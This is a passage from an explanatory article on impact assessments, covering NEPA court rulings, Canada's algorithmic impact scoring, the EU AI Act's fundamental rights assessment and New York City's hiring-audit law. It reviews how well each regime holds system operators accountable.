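The pipeline runs from North Dakota to Illinois and passes under Lake Oahe, near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The Army Corps of Engineers relied on a short environmental assessment to approve the lake crossing. Work on the crossing stalled in the winter of 2016–17, when the Corps withheld permission, but the new administration granted it and oil began to flow commercially in June 2017.

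In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Corps should have prepared a full impact statement, cancelled the permission for the crossing, and in July ordered the operator to empty the pipeline. An appeals court suspended that order before it took effect. In January 2021 the court overturned the order but agreed that the Corps had broken the law and still had to prepare a full statement. The pipeline was still carrying oil when Data & Society published its report that June.

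The tribes had won their argument about the assessment without stopping the project. That outcome fits the general pattern. Courts ordinarily cancel an unlawful agency decision but less often issue an injunction, according to the Congressional Research Service. To get an injunction, opponents have to meet further tests, including the seriousness of the harm and the public interest. Those tests are harder to meet once a company has finished building the project and customers rely on it.

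### How the model changed in 2025

The Supreme Court narrowed the role of judges further in a case about the Uinta Basin Railway, a planned line of about 85 miles in Utah, intended mainly to carry more waxy crude oil to refineries elsewhere. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved the line without studying in detail the effects of more drilling at one end and more refining at the other. An appeals court cancelled parts of the approval and the impact statement in 2023, partly because the Board hadn't adequately considered wildlife near the drilling or Gulf Coast communities near the refineries.

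The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 on 29 May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The majority held that the Board didn't have to analyse projects separate from the railway in time or place, even if the railway made them more likely. It also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement covers and how much detail it contains. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) notes that three justices would have decided the case on a narrower ground. In their view, the Board could not legally reject the railway over the oil it would carry, so studying the oil's effects could not have changed the Board's decision.

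The ruling also made a bad assessment less likely to get a project cancelled. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a court can send a flawed review back to the agency and leave the approval in place in the meantime.

The White House council had meanwhile withdrawn its rules, which had applied across the government since 1978. A federal appeals court had questioned in November 2024 whether the council had the authority to make them binding. President Trump ordered the council to propose rescinding them in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 11 April. The council gave agencies twelve months to revise their own procedures and advised them to keep following existing practice in the meantime. The Interior Department, which includes BLM, issued its changes in July.

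These rules had specified several of the ten components. As the U.S. Supreme Court described them in 1989, they required agencies to ask the public for comments on a draft statement, respond to serious opposing views and discuss mitigation. The statute still requires agencies to take public comments on the scope of a full statement, but much of the rest now depends on each agency's procedures. Agencies therefore have more say over what counts as a good assessment, and judges have less room to disagree. This resembles legal endogeneity, except that the organisations defining compliance are public agencies.

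Lawyers disagree about whether this is a loss. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, argue that some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a weapon against infrastructure. Behimer and Courchesne, in *NEPA Without CEQ*, describe the year's changes as attacks on a cornerstone of environmental law. A critic quoted by Mills, in *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*, says agencies now behave as if NEPA were "meaningless". That is too strong as a description of the law, because agencies must still produce the studies and courts can still reject an unreasonable one. But a challenge like the one at Sand Creek would probably be harder to win now if BLM chose to leave an effect out.

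### Which lessons survive

Data & Society's central lesson still holds after these corrections: assessment needs a forum with power over the actor. *Robertson* makes this requirement stricter. Somebody must have the authority to reject or change the project, and somebody outside the deciding agency must be able to challenge the study.

The Dakota Access case strengthens the lesson about timing. The ruling came years after the oil began to flow, when stopping the pipeline had become much harder than refusing permission would have been. The ski resort case also supports the link between public access and consultation, because publishing the draft let the state's game department put its much higher estimate of deer losses on the record.

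Data & Society was confident that lawsuits would refine the standards over time, but that looks less likely since 2025, when the Supreme Court limited what judges can require. The report did warn that no such standard is permanently settled, and it acknowledged that American courts had often failed Black, Brown and Indigenous communities. It cites the environmental lawyer Luke Cole, who argued in 1992 that when unwanted facilities end up in neighbourhoods where people of color live, environmental law has succeeded rather than failed. On that view, a process could have all ten components working and still put the danger in the same places.

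## What the framework shows about assessments of algorithms

Data & Society used its ten components to examine three rules for algorithms: a requirement for Canadian federal departments, a bill in the US Congress and the European Commission's draft AI Act. The three differed on what counts as a harm, how to measure it and who can force a change. The table summarizes the 2021 comparison.

| | Canada's questionnaire | US bill of 2019 | EU draft of 2021 |
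|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The department buying the system | Companies that build and sell systems | The developer |
| To whom | Voters, public commenters and the courts | A federal regulator | A "notified body" that checks compliance |
| When | Before use | Before use or sale, and for existing systems too | Before use |
| Who can read it | The public | Whoever the company chooses, and courts in a lawsuit | The public, in part |
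| Main weakness | Yes-or-no answers with no real forum to judge them | No ready way to examine the assessment | Few chances to object or seek redress |

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's rule was the only one of the three already in operation in 2021. The Treasury Board, which oversees federal spending, requires departments to fill in a questionnaire about any automated system that helps them make decisions about people. Critics cited by Data & Society objected that the answers don't show how officials reached them or whether anyone with relevant expertise took part. The defence department had decided it could skip the questionnaire for software in a hiring-diversity project because the software didn't make the final decision on a candidate.

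That argument would be hard to make now because, under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that support decisions as well as systems that make them.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an official guide dated May 2026, sets out the scoring.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
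| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

A department adds up its risk points and, if it has at least 80 percent of the mitigation points (62 of 77), takes 15 percent off the total. It then divides the result by 169. A score of up to 25 percent is Level I (little to no impact), up to 50 percent is Level II (moderate), up to 75 percent is Level III (high), and anything higher is Level IV (very high).

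A system with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which puts it at Level III. If it also has 62 mitigation points, its risk points fall to 76.5, or 45 percent, which puts it at Level II.

This drop changes what the department must do. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The department also needs approval to run the system, from its deputy head at Level III and from the Treasury Board at Level IV. Neither requirement applies at Level II. Levels II and III require a review by at least one qualified expert, and Level IV requires two. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary.

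The scoring has some odd results. The 67 points for other mitigation are 87 percent of the mitigation total, so a department can earn the full deduction without any points for consultation. A system with the highest possible scores for impact and decision, and none elsewhere, would get 36 percent and be placed in Level II. The guide also tells officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a system look safer when the question is about risk.

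Departments have to repeat the assessment before launch, publish the final version and update it when the system changes, which avoids the problem of a one-time assessment. The forum is still weak. The Treasury Board can penalise departments that break the Directive, but it is part of the same government. The Directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision, but it gives those people no way to challenge the assessment itself.

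### What visa applicants learn from an assessment

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared one of these published assessments with what applicants wrote online. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The software can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one, and officers make the final decision on every application. The department's answers put the system at Level II, and the department rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

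The researchers analysed the assessment and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. They also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums, dated from June 2021 to September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the three that dealt specifically with visitor visas, which made up about 5 percent of the posts.

Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. The assessment listed bias tests and audit trails but repeatedly noted that the documents were not public, and it gave little detail on which facts about an applicant the software used. The peer review was more informative and identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. The reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

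None of this helped applicants understand their own cases. One Reddit user said a friend who reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours was refused a transit visa because of insufficient funds. Others asked whether their nationality or a US visa would affect the outcome. Applicants also described how waiting affected their lives. One, who was due to give birth in November, wanted her parents with her and feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later.

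Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment doesn't give applicants the reasoning behind decisions, overlooks differences between countries and fails to treat waiting as a harm. The study provides convincing evidence of what the documents leave out, but much less evidence of what the software does. Reddit users aren't a representative sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and their posts rarely mention the algorithm. Immigration lawyers had already complained of generic refusals linked to Chinook, a separate tool that summarises files for officers, so a vague refusal letter is poor evidence about the sorting software. The researchers also give no figures for waiting times before and after the department introduced the sorting software. Those figures would be a useful impact measure because they would capture the harm much more directly than a score the department gives itself.

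### The American bill

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have required companies above a certain size to assess systems used in areas such as lending, housing and medicine, but let each company decide whether to publish the result. Data & Society names a federal regulator as the forum but also objects that there was no forum to examine the assessments. Both can be true only if the regulator has authority over the companies but doesn't routinely see their assessments. A court could obtain an assessment during a lawsuit, but somebody would first need enough evidence to sue.

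The bill's sponsors introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The 2022 version would have partly closed this gap. Companies would have kept their full assessments but had to send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, which would have put some of the information in a public database.

The 2019, 2022 and 2023 bills lapsed when their Congresses ended. In September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive national AI law, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), and states and cities were making their own rules.

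### Europe's fundamental rights assessment

The EU's 2021 draft AI regulation put most of the work on developers, who would have to document high-risk systems and show that those systems complied with the law. Data & Society thought this was closer to industrial safety rules than to impact assessment. The public would have little opportunity to question a system's purpose, and the people checking it might know little about the lives it affected.

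The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, kept these duties for developers and lets many of them certify their own compliance. It also created a separate duty for organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The duty doesn't cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as roads or water and electricity supplies, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment*. It also doesn't cover most private employers that use AI to choose staff.

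The organisation must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also identify which groups of people the system is likely to affect and what specific harm they might suffer. Finally, it must explain how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This assessment comes closer to what Data & Society wanted than a developer's technical file does, because the risks depend on where and how an organisation uses the system.

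The organisation has to send the finished assessment to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval. Article 27 doesn't require the organisation to consult the people affected or publish the assessment. Other parts of the Act, however, require public authorities to enter a summary in an EU database and allow people to complain to the regulator.

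The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare office with an existing system may therefore go more than three years without needing an assessment.

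The amendments also let organisations copy relevant parts of their data protection assessment into the new one, for which the EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire. Copying saves work, but the copied sections may cover harms that have little to do with personal data less thoroughly. As in Canada, the quality of the assessments will depend largely on the questions.

### Three kinds of audit

An audit checks a system against a benchmark, such as a contract, a technical standard or a law. Data & Society sorts audits by who does them and how much of the system the auditor can see.

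| Auditor | What the auditor can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | The design and the outputs | A forum, and standards set with the people affected |
| Outsiders the company hires | The design and the outputs | A forum, unless the law provides one; public access and consultation |
| Outsiders without access | The outputs only | Legal authority, a fixed trigger, a check before harm occurs and a forum with power |

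Staff are in the best position to find out why a system works as it does, but even they can find this difficult because engineers often reuse data and models without knowing where they came from. Researchers have therefore proposed "datasheets" and "model cards", which would help an assessor. Datasheets record how people collected a dataset, and model cards record how a model performed in tests and what it is unsuitable for.

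Hired outsiders are more independent, but the client sets the limits of the job and may keep the findings confidential.

Outsiders without inside access can choose their own questions. The news organisation ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to study COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. Investigations like this have alerted the public to many algorithmic harms. But they come after people have started using the system, and the company can respond with design details that the investigators could not check. They also depend on public attention to bring about change.

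More audits don't solve the problem either. Allegheny County's child welfare software went through several kinds of review, but nobody had the authority to decide what to do when the findings conflicted.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 of 2021 gives audits by hired outsiders the legal backing that Data & Society said they needed. Employers in New York City that use certain software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine employers that don't comply.

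The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If the software selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software.

The law also has a weak trigger. It applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers are the first to decide whether theirs does. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), including Jacob Metcalf, studied the effect in *Null Compliance*. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, didn't use such software, or had decided that the law didn't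 cover theirs.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law handled complaints badly and made mistakes when checking employers' compliance. It had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its software nor posted an audit. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one.

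The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients that November, predicts more aggressive enforcement. The prediction concerns the department's work in general, so it isn't evidence that the hiring law now works.

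New York's experience supports Data & Society's emphasis on the forum, but it also shows that a regulator with the power to fine employers achieves little if it relies on them to identify themselves. The Comptroller's figures concern compliance, however, and don't show whether the published audits made hiring any fairer.

### Is documentation worth having without a strong forum?

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, law professor Andrew Selbst (2021) makes a good case for assessments even if companies do them grudgingly. Selbst argues that because the companies building these systems know most about them, they will inevitably do much of the assessing, and their own habits will then shape what the law means in practice. This is close to Data & Society's worry about legal endogeneity, but Selbst draws a more hopeful conclusion.

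Selbst argues that an assessment should make designers think about possible harm while the system is still easy to change, and that it should leave a record of what they decided and why. Selbst expects the first purpose to be met only in organisations that feel a social obligation, since the others will do the minimum the law requires. But the record is useful whatever the organisation's motives, because lawmakers and the public know too little about how design choices lead to harm, and without that knowledge lawmakers would be partly guessing when they write rules.

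Selbst acknowledges that this approach has risks. Reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, and they might waste it on a stopgap. Some uses, such as facial recognition, may be dangerous enough to justify stricter rules immediately. Selbst also doesn't expect assessments to be enough in the long run.

Data & Society and Selbst agree on quite a lot. Data & Society cites Selbst's earlier work for the point that even a bureaucratic duty to keep records encourages companies to learn how their systems work. They differ on how useful those records are when nobody outside the company can force it to make changes.

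Canada's experience gives some support to Selbst's argument. Das and colleagues could compare the visa system's "little to no impact" rating with applicants' experiences only because the government had published the assessment. The immigration department's decision to keep a model it could explain may also be an example of better design, though the study doesn't show that the assessment rule led to that decision.

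New York's law is a problem for Selbst's argument, because an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it has no audit to publish. Even a law that aims only to produce information needs somebody to check who is covered and make them publish. Data & Society wants a forum that can do more than this, including ordering changes to a system. Canada had no such forum, and researchers still found its published documents useful, but visa applicants had to ask on Reddit how much money they should show.
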